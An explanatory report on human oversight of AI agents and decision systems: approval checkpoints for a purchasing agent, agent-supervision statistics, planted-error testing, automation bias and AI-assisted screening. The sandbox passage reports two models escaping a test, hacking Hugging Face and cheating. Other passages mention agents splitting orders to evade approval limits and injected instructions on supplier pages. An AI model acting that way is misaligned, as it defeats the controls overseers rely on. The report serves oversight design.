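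Both frameworks treat autonomy as something people set, but they differ on who may approve an agent's actions. Feng and colleagues define a "user" as whoever issues the request, human or AI, so one agent could approve another's actions. Singapore's checkpoints need a human to give approval. Singapore's approach is better for spending money, because a second agent can catch mistakes but can't be held accountable for them. A company could still have an AI check each request before a person sees it.

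They also differ on who identifies the important actions. In Singapore's framework, the organisation defines the checkpoints. At Feng and colleagues' level 4, the user can mark some actions in advance, but the agent may have to identify others. A fixed rule, such as "stop before any order above $500", is cruder but much easier to test. Level 5 has no approval points, so it would fit Singapore's framework only for work with no steps significant enough to need approval.

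### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk scales with autonomy, according to the summary in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A simple purchasing mistake shows why this is plausible. For example, an agent might plan to order 100 times as many bolts as a factory wants. If the manager reviews the plan, correcting the mistake takes a minute. If the manager sees only the finished orders, it takes a phone call to the supplier. If nobody checks until the lorry arrives, the factory already owns the extra bolts.

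Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but describe two exceptions. One is work so complex that a person's input would make the result worse. The other is a closed environment, or sandbox, from which the agent's actions can't affect the outside world.

The sandbox exception looks weaker than it did in 2025. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a sandboxed test, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code, to cheat on the test (Hürriyet Daily News, *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct*, 2026). As with any other control, someone has to check that a sandbox works.

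A better reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that autonomy is only one source of risk. A ban on full autonomy would prohibit the harmless calculator agent but allow an agent with payroll access and an inattentive supervisor. Their conclusion is convincing for agents that can access large sums of money, personal data or other people's computers, but it is too broad because it also covers agents that can't.

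The question has also become less hypothetical. *Defining AI Agents*, from September 2026, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Two months later, Google's threat analysts described a cyberattack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish without human direction, according to the consultant Mark Neely in *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (2026). Somebody presumably started that agent, so whether it was "fully" autonomous depends on the definition.

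### How people supervise agents in practice

The most detailed usage data comes from Anthropic, which sells agents. Its researchers studied data from late 2025 and early 2026. They sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running code or sending a message. They also studied Claude Code, the company's own programming agent, where they could follow whole sessions.

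Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee agents, moving from in the loop to on the loop as they gain experience. It concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

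The first part is reasonable, but the interruption rate is weak evidence of good supervision. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. These are mostly signs of people trying to get their work done. The figures don't show how many harmful actions users stopped, or how many they missed after turning approvals off.

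The trend has other possible explanations. Claude Code requires manual approval by default, so some new users may approve each action manually only because they haven't found the setting to turn this off. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session.

Supervising agents also gets harder as they work for longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Among the customers' agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. People may therefore be providing the least supervision on the tasks where the most can go wrong.

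Claude Code stops on its own to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These stops are useful, but only 11% of the times it stopped were to get approval before acting, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not stop at the right moments. A company still needs approval points that don't depend on whether the agent stops on its own.

Across the customers' agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 irreversible actions in this sample. At the same rate, about three of the factory's 410 actions would be irreversible. If so few actions are irreversible, requiring a person to approve only those would add little friction, which weakens Anthropic's case against mandatory approval, at least for this narrower rule.

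The study has serious limits, most of which Anthropic describes itself. It covers one company's models, and Claude did the classifying. The researchers found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound. They couldn't see any review that customers carried out later, or reliably tell real work from tests. Software, which made up nearly half of the tool calls, is unusually easy to check because people can run it and see whether it works, which they can't do with a supplier contract. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer approval rules, so it would be useful for somebody else to make the same measurements.

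There is little research to compare with Anthropic's earlier study. A later Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, up to April 2026, but it comes from the same developer and covers the same product. The earlier study also cites outside work. Pan and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners and found that the agents companies run tend to be simple and supervised by humans. Sarkar (2025) found that experienced developers are more likely to accept code written by agents. Both results are consistent with Anthropic's, but neither shows whether the supervision works.

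### What Microsoft prescribes

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft's AI division published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models and opened a public consultation on it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the division, described the code as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that Microsoft intends the 37-page draft to guide model development from 2027 onward.

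THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. If the purchasing agent needs approval for a $900 order of bolts and the approver is on holiday, then under the code it should leave the workshop short rather than split the purchase into two $450 orders that need no approval.

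This behavior would be valuable in a model, but customers can't yet rely on it because Microsoft had not used the draft in training. A separate, similarly named document, Microsoft's *AI code of conduct*, already applies to customers who build on its AI services. It requires strong technical controls on their applications' inputs and outputs, including the applications' decisions and actions.

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), also argues that companies shouldn't depend on a model's good behaviour. They should treat advanced models like powerful employees, who may make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. They should assume that a model is compromised and contain it from the start. The controls on what it can reach and do must sit outside the model, where it can't alter them. Every meaningful action should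 leave a tamper-proof record that people can read, and an authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task.

Nadella also wants models to show their reasoning, but considers this insufficient because nobody yet knows how to make that reasoning consistently faithful. He supports using models to test each other, but warns that this can create "nested black boxes", with one opaque system monitoring another. That risk is a good argument against letting an AI approver make the final decision.

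Nadella's essay is more useful to a buyer than the draft code because a company can test its own permissions and stop button right away. Microsoft sells software for managing permissions, so the advice suits its business. In November, Nadella told an audience in Sydney that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail. Neely compares this to a delegations register, the list of who in a company may sign for what, and suspects that most companies have never put their agents on one.

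A junior buyer with a $500 limit who spends $5,000 may be fired, and knowing this probably keeps most buyers within their limits. A company can't count on the same deterrent with an AI agent, which can also place many orders before anyone notices. The company therefore has to enforce the agent's limit in the payment system as well as record it on the register.

### Sorting the purchasing agent's actions

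The factory can now sort the 410 actions into four classes. The amounts are illustrative, and a larger company would set them higher.

| Class | Actions | Number this month | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Reading stock levels and catalogue prices | 360 | None, unless something goes wrong |
| Logged | Asking known suppliers for quotes, and orders of up to $500 from them | 42 | A clerk reviews a sample each day |
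| Approved | Orders above $500, first orders from new suppliers, anything non-refundable | 8 | A buyer approves each one beforehand |
| Forbidden | Changing suppliers' bank details, raising its own limits, signing contracts | 0 | People do these themselves |

The free actions still leave an automatic record, as Nadella recommends, but nobody has to check it routinely. Letting the agent read data can also be risky. It has no reason to open personnel files, and a supplier's web page could contain hidden instructions to it. Putting an action in the forbidden class limits the damage from such instructions only if the agent's account lacks permission to perform that action, so writing "never change bank details" in the agent's own instructions is not enough.

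The logged orders need a limit on the total as well as on each order, say a total of $1,000 per supplier per day. Otherwise the agent could split a large purchase into small ones, perhaps only because a supplier offers free delivery on small parcels. The factory could also hold these orders until four o'clock, so that a clerk who notices a mistake at noon can delete the order instead of having to return the goods.

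Each approval should cover one supplier, item, quantity and price. If the supplier later raises the price, the agent has to ask again. If nobody answers, the request should expire, because the human would no longer be in the loop if the order went through after an hour's silence.

The stop button should cancel held orders, block the agent's account and halt any other agents it has passed work to. It should also list the orders already sent, because stopping halfway can cause problems. For example, if the agent has ordered a new pump but not the fittings, a person needs that list to finish or reverse the job.

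### When approval becomes a habit

A cautious manager who approved all 410 actions, at 20 seconds each, would spend almost two hours and twenty minutes, nearly all of it on routine lookups such as the price of sandpaper. Spending five minutes on each of the eight requests in the approved class would take 40 minutes and allow time to open each quote and compare it with last year's price.

Suppose four of the 410 actions are mistakes, two in the large orders and two in the small ones. If a buyer has to approve every action, only about one request in 100 contains a mistake. Clicking "approve" without reading is right 99% of the time, and it becomes easier each time it causes no trouble. If the buyer sees only the eight large orders, one in four contains a mistake, which is good reason to keep reading them. The factory can no longer stop the two small mistakes beforehand, but each can cost it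 at most $500.

If the approval screen shows only the agent's summary ("best price for bolts, recommended") beside a large green button, the buyer can start approving out of habit almost as easily with eight requests as with 410. The screen should show the supplier's actual quote, the current stock and the last price paid. The factory should also record how long each approval takes and how often the buyer refuses, because a buyer who has approved 300 requests in four seconds each isn't reviewing them.

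Approving orders out of habit also weakens the evidence for relaxing the rules later. After a year without a refusal, the manager may want to raise the limit from $500 to $1,000. If the buyer really checked *n* orders and found no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*. After 1,000 orders that is 0.3%, or an expected loss of at most $3 on a $1,000 order, even if every mistake wastes the whole sum. Five minutes of the buyer's time costs about the same. But at eight orders a month, the factory would need more than ten years to reach 1,000 orders, and any the buyer approved without checking wouldn't count. The factory may as well keep the approval point, which takes 40 minutes a month.

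## Testing whether the human overseer catches errors

An organisation can have a trained reviewer, a stop button and a signed policy without knowing whether the reviewer notices the AI system's errors. The most direct test is to insert known errors into the reviewer's work and count how many the reviewer catches. Few organisations publish such results, but researchers have run related experiments on cadets, recruiters and bankers, and a large Swedish trial has compared cancer screening with and without AI. The results vary widely, mostly with what the overseer knows and can check.

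### Planting errors and counting catches

Suppose staff in a benefits office approve or overrule an AI system's recommendations. A tester mixes 40 wrong recommendations with 360 correct ones, and the staff review all 400 without knowing which are wrong.

| | Staff overrule | Staff approve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Correct recommendations | 36 | 324 | 360 |

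The *hit rate* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers overrule, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that they overrule, here 36 out of 360, or 10%. Neither rate means much without the other, because a reviewer who overruled everything would have a perfect hit rate, and one who overruled a random tenth of the cases would score 10% on both.

Real errors are usually much rarer than planted ones, so these staff can look competent in the test and still add more errors than they remove. If the system makes 10,000 recommendations a month and 1% are wrong, the staff catch 75 of the 100 errors but also overrule 990 correct recommendations. If their word is final, the office makes 1,015 wrong decisions a month, compared with 100 if it had simply followed the system. Having a second person check the 1,065 overrulings may be enough to fix this, but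 the office won't know it needs that check unless it measures both rates.

The tester should repeat the test with less time per case, and again at the end of a long shift. If a reviewer catches 75% of errors with two minutes per case but 45% with 30 seconds, a reviewer who has seven hours can properly handle about 210 cases a day. The office then has a reason not to assign 800, which would leave only about 30 seconds for each.

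The errors planted for the test should include mistakes the system has really made, because a tester who only invents errors may make them too easy to catch. They should also include omissions, such as a fraud case the system failed to flag, because people can miss an error when nothing prompts them to look. Someone has to remove every planted error before it takes effect.

Small tests give only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches errors. If a reviewer catches 30 of 40 planted errors, the true hit rate could plausibly be from 60% to 86%. With 150 of 200, the range narrows to about 69% to 81%. But planting errors too densely makes reviewers unusually alert. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. It is probably best to plant errors sparsely in everyday work over several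 months. Airports do something similar when they add fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

### Friend or enemy, with seven seconds to decide

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest military-themed experiment on automation bias, a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as tail shape to decide whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's.

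After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had ten rounds of 7 or 10 seconds each, with part of the aircraft obscured. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described in the instructions as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

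Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the chance of changing an answer was about 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a moderate background in it, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident.

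A changed answer isn't necessarily automation bias, though, since some of the advice was right. Participants also had good reason to take advice, because they averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who is open to influence from AI than of how trained operators would perform.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they counted how often people switched to an AI's wrong answer in the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer against a guide. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time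 and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the civilians. Knowing how to identify aircraft may protect people from bad advice as much as knowing about AI does, although practice scores didn't predict automation bias in the study's analysis.

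Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds, against 4.6%), even though it was right no more often than the other adviser. Kahn and colleagues take the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but in this experiment the description was no guide to accuracy. A vendor's marketing claims could presumably influence users in the same way.

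The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which it calls *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to distrust a reliable machine. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because it appears to include rounds where a cadet was already right and had nothing to change. For the cadets, it covers 516 rounds, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they got AI advice.

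The result for the cadets is encouraging, but it doesn't show that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets volunteered, nobody would die if they were wrong, and chatbots became common in the three years between the two surveys. The design also couldn't test whether people notice what an AI has failed to report.

### The Patriot deaths of 2003

Real crews have made both kinds of mistake. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado bomber, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Two days later another battery locked on to an American F-16, and the following week a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

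The crew that fired on the Tornado had about 60 seconds to decide whether the approaching object was a bomber or an Iraqi missile, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries worked largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That design suited heavy missile attacks, but SpaceNews reports that Iraq launched only nine ballistic missiles over 30 days of major combat, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties.

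With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a tiny false-alarm rate was enough to cause disaster. If the system mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. A test that used only incoming missiles would not have revealed these false alarms.

An operator who doubted the software would also have had little to check it against. MIT Technology Review quotes the board's finding that the system for telling friend from foe "performed very poorly". The batteries had little or no contact with the crews of the radar planes, who were tracking friendly aircraft and could have told them to hold fire.

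Automation bias is therefore only part of the explanation. According to Aviation Week's *Tornado shoot-down lesson*, investigators named a failure of the Tornado's own identification equipment as a prime cause of its loss, but also warned operators never to become "overly reliant" on their machines. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley, the engineering psychologist who led the US Army's later work on Patriot operators' vigilance, describes a complex mix of human and machine failures. Army researchers recommended giving operators more effective control and re-examining how much expertise a crew needs, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*.

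Crews can also err by rejecting correct information from a machine, so telling them to trust it less would not prevent every error. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

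### Recruiters who overruled the AI but kept its bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers stop an AI system from discriminating. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

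The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier completed a timed addition task and decided how much of a loan to repay. Professionals who were hiring earned more if their applicant had done well at the addition, and those lending earned more if theirs had repaid more. About a third of the professionals chose without AI advice. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and somewhat favouring Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

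Working alone, the professionals slightly favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, only the gender preference disappeared. With the generic AI, which was discriminatory, they discriminated against women and Italians. They were as likely to follow this AI as the fair one.

They didn't follow either very closely. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. They overruled it often, but its bias still got through because they didn't overrule it in the right cases. An auditor who only counted how often they overruled the AI would have wrongly concluded that the oversight was excellent.

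In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the combined decisions for bias, since testing the AI alone can't show how people will use its advice. The experiment was artificial, because few employers hire people for mental arithmetic alone, but its participants did this kind of work for a living.

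In a more recent University of Washington experiment, people who screened job applicants with biased AI advice also tended to mirror the bias, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to detect subconscious prejudice. Such a test is easy to add, but most of the bias remained.

### When adding a person makes the result worse

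*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone and how well the two did together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

This finding is easy to misread. Martech Zone, a marketing site, reports the average gap as 0.23 standard deviations, a modest effect, but describes the human-AI combination as worse than "either working alone". The combination can do worse than the better of the two and still beat the other. Suppose an AI alone is right 90% of the time, a doctor alone 80%, and the doctor using the AI 85%. The doctor has improved, but the patients would have been better off with the AI's answer.

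The losses were in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. MIT Sloan notes that combinations of people and AI also worked well when the people were better than the AI on their own. Most human oversight consists of decisions, often about the output of a system that is more accurate than the overseer. This is probably more common now, because AI has improved greatly since mid-2023.

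A reviewer who lowers average accuracy by spoiling a few routine decisions may still be worth having if they also stop a rare catastrophe. Experiments with everyday tasks would hardly show this benefit, so an organisation that relies on this argument should plant some catastrophic errors and see whether the reviewer stops them.

How judgments are combined also seems to matter. A study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, made by people and AI models for over 2,100 written cases, found that mixed groups were more accurate than either doctors or AI alone. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, this was because the two made different mistakes, which cancelled out. Reviewers with enough time should record their own view before they see the AI's answer, to keep their mistakes independent of its mistakes, and look again at cases where the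 two disagree.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast screening. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, which is expensive and hard to staff. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either double reading or a process with AI.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI was used in breast cancer screening. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations got each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations, and radiologists were to recall those women for more tests unless the finding was obviously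 a false alarm.

The AI also marked suspicious spots on examinations with scores of 8 or above. The radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but the software hid the marks until they chose to display them. They were told to do this only at the end of each reading, so they had a chance to form their own view of the image before seeing the marks. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's images they would read, so that the better radiologists wouldn't all end up in one group.

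The final results are from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Lancet*, January 2026). The table combines them with the earlier figures.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
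| Hit rate (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI process found 76 more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Of the extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some *in situ* cancers would never harm the patient, but about half of these 23 were high-grade and so more likely to cause harm.

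The trial's main measure was the rate of cancers that appear between screenings, because screening missed many of them. The rate was 12% lower with AI, which ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports as a reduction, but the difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could be anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial aimed to rule out a rate more than 20% higher, and narrowly did so.

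This result matters for oversight because the AI's score determined how many radiologists read each woman's images. If the AI gave a cancer a low score, only one radiologist would read the images, and that radiologist would already have seen the score. If this had caused many cancers to be missed, more cancers should have been found between screenings.

Screening programmes elsewhere have reported similar gains. In a German study of 463,094 women, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. In Denmark, the rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while false positives fell, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Neither study was randomised, so other differences may explain part of the improvement.

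### Why the result may not transfer to targeting or hiring

The Swedish trial compared two whole processes. It had no planted errors and no group in which the AI worked alone, and it didn't measure how often radiologists corrected the AI. The results show that this process works better than Sweden's old one, but not how much of the improvement is due to the overseers.

The trial's radiologists also had advantages that most overseers lack. Each could examine the image, which is evidence independent of the AI's opinion, and 11 of the 16 read more than 5,000 examinations a year. At least one radiologist looked at every woman's scan, but a recruiter who sees only the top of a ranked list has no comparable evidence about the applicants below it.

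Doctors also find out when they were wrong. A biopsy shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, and Sweden's cancer registry records most of the cases that screening missed. An employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. After a strike, a military may not learn who was in the building, and may not investigate thoroughly.

A false alarm in cancer screening leads to a frightening few weeks and further tests, but a wrong strike can't be undone. An enemy will also try to fool a targeting system, a problem that screening software doesn't face with tumours, so a hit rate measured last year may no longer hold for targeting.

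The trial's methods apply to other settings better than its results do. An employer could randomly assign applications to a process with or without AI, have recruiters judge applications before seeing the AI's ranking, and interview a random sample of the applicants it would have rejected. A military could test target review on past cases where it now knows the truth.

### Green's objection to requiring oversight

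In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) reviews 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He says requiring oversight can then also do harm, because it makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the output.

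For example, an agency may hesitate to buy a program that wrongly stops one benefit in 20. If the rules require a caseworker to approve each decision, the purchase looks responsible. But the caseworker gets 300 cases a day and no extra information, approves nearly all of them, and has to explain any that newspapers report. In 2025, Green was still saying that overseers have many cases to review and little time (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

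He would replace this with "institutional oversight" in two stages. The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

Green's pessimism about human overseers may be too general. The West Point cadets rejected most of the bad advice they got, and the Swedish radiologists worked well with AI. Both groups had relevant skills and something to check the AI against, so their success is a reason to require those conditions, but it doesn't justify a policy that requires only a signature.

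Institutions also can't see individual cases. A public review might establish that a benefits program is accurate on average, but a claimant who missed an appointment because she was in hospital still needs someone who can read her letter and reverse the decision. Despite its discouraging results, the Joint Research Centre's team calls human oversight essential and wants to build a wider monitoring system around it.

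Green's second stage, public approval, has two problems. A military can't seek public approval for a classified targeting system, though a legislative committee might stand in for the public. A vote can also legitimise a bad system, as an overseer's signature can.

The first stage of his proposal is the strongest part. An agency couldn't count human review as a safeguard until a test had shown that reviewers catch errors. The caseworker with 300 cases a day would probably fail that test before anybody lost a benefit, and the blame would then belong with whoever set the caseload.

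### Signs that oversight is failing

An inspector who lacks time for a full test can still find some warning signs in an organisation's logs or in a short conversation with its reviewers.

| Sign | How to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near-total approval | Compare the refusals with the errors an independent audit finds | The system may really be that accurate |
| Very short review times | Compare the logged time with the time it takes to open the evidence | The cases may be simple, or the reviewer may have read the file earlier |
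| No power to refuse | Ask for the last few refusals and what happened to the people who made them | Nobody has yet needed to refuse |
| No independent information | Ask what the reviewer could look up if the AI's explanation were missing | Rarely any |

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of how well reviewers catch errors, whether they are checking benefit claims or an AI agent's purchases. Suppose reviewers approve 1,996 of 2,000 outputs, and an auditor rechecks 200 of the approved ones and finds three errors. The approved outputs then probably include about 30 errors in total. Even if all four refusals were correct, the reviewers caught only four of roughly 34 errors, or 12%. If the auditor had found no errors, the same approval rate would be much less worrying.

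Review times have to come from logs of individual cases, not from an overall pace such as Maven's thousand targets in a day. An average can also mislead, since a reviewer who spends ten minutes on one case and two seconds on each of the next 20 averages about 30 seconds per case.

A reviewer can have the formal power to refuse but lack it in practice, for instance when only refusals need a written explanation. A manager can also ask for reasons for approvals, or at least for a sample of them, and shouldn't count refusals against a reviewer's productivity.

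Missing information is the most serious of the four signs, because a reviewer can't make up for it with more time or courage. A reviewer who sees only a score and the AI's reasons for it can judge whether those reasons sound plausible, but a wrong score can also have plausible reasons. If nobody can supply a separate source, such as a recent photograph, the original application or a phone call to the person affected, the organisation should stop counting the review as a safeguard and limit what the system may do.

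## Whether enterprise uses are less controversial than combat uses

Officials and vendors often treat AI for office work as less controversial than AI for combat. This could mean that enterprise uses attract less dispute or that they carry less risk. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the amount of public dispute is not a reliable measure of risk. A supply program that miscounts shells may never make the news, and thousands of people may protest a fairly harmless tool because it threatens their jobs.

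### Where the disputes are

Polls, lawsuits, staff protests, legislation and refused contracts all give some measure of dispute.

In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2023, 71% of American adults opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions. In an Ipsos survey of 28 countries published in 2021, 61% opposed lethal autonomous weapons. The questions and populations differ too much to rank the two uses, but the hiring figure suggests that some enterprise uses are controversial too. Opposition in the Pew survey also depended on the human role, dropping to 41% for AI that only reviews job applications.

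Lawsuits are more common over enterprise uses than combat uses, partly because the people affected are more often able to sue. A rejected applicant in California can take a software company to court, but a family living beside a misidentified target usually can't sue the military that fired, and may never learn that software was involved.

Workers have protested over both military and business uses of AI. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis programme, and Google let the contract lapse. In March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor, in its dispute with the Pentagon, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But one of the largest labour disputes to involve AI was about a business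 use. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and their demands included limits on AI in scriptwriting.

The EU has passed binding rules for hiring and benefits software, while the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have produced no treaty. That could mean that lawmakers worry more about such software than about weapons, or that they disagree less about it.

Most refused contracts are for military and surveillance work. Michael Connor, who runs Open MIC, a nonprofit that helps shareholders press technology companies on ethics, says that working with the military can considerably harm a vendor's reputation. But he would judge each contract separately, since armed forces also buy AI for jobs like automating invoices.

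The evidence only partly supports the claim that enterprise uses are less controversial than combat uses. Most office tools attract no dispute, but AI used in hiring, benefits and surveillance attracts about as much as many military uses do.

### The case that office work is safer

Most office errors are cheap and somebody can put them right, whereas nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong house.

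Michael Kanaan, a deputy chief information officer in the Pentagon's AI office, made a similar case in July 2024. He said that AI's most profound effects would be in the back office, at least in the short term, and that people overlooked this work because it lacks the glamour of warfighting. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said the tasks that "clutter the mission" are easier to start with and "present less risk".

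Some of the enterprise uses Kanaan listed carry little risk, such as budget paperwork, better spreadsheets and help with chaplains' sermons. Others, such as translation for intelligence analysts and scheduling for pilots, carry more. If a program mistranslates an intercepted phone call, a farmer discussing fertiliser could end up on a list of suspected bomb-makers.

So Kanaan is right about the typical office task, but the label "enterprise" doesn't make a particular task safe.

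### What the Pentagon's office programmes require

GenAI.mil, the platform that gives defence staff access to commercial AI models, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, Nextgov reported. The department's January strategy set no level of human control for it or for Enterprise Agents, the project that develops AI agents for administrative work, so much of the checking is up to local managers. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that staff may not bring the official any work they haven't run through AI at least once. As described, the rule requires staff to use AI but not to check its output.

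Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home can replace four hours on government systems. The official said that GenAI.mil could not connect to other software, build agents or work inside an inbox. These limits are frustrating, but they reduce the risk, because a chatbot without access to an inbox can't send anything. They may not apply to everyone, since in July the platform's task force was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents. Once a user can build agents, GenAI.mil performs a different function for that user and needs a new rating.

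The rules for AI-assisted software are much more specific. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that all AI-written code counts as "unverified input" and must go through the same reviews and security tests as human-written code. Developers remain fully accountable for AI-written code and must record which models and versions they used. They may not put non-public code into AI services that the Pentagon hasn't approved.

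Oddly, a person must approve an AI's edit to the safety functions of a weapon's software, but the Pentagon's autonomy directive doesn't require anyone to approve each strike the weapon makes. A reasonable explanation is that the reviewer of an edit can take a week, and one good review protects every later use, whereas a ship's gun must fire within seconds. This explanation is much less convincing for a planned attack.

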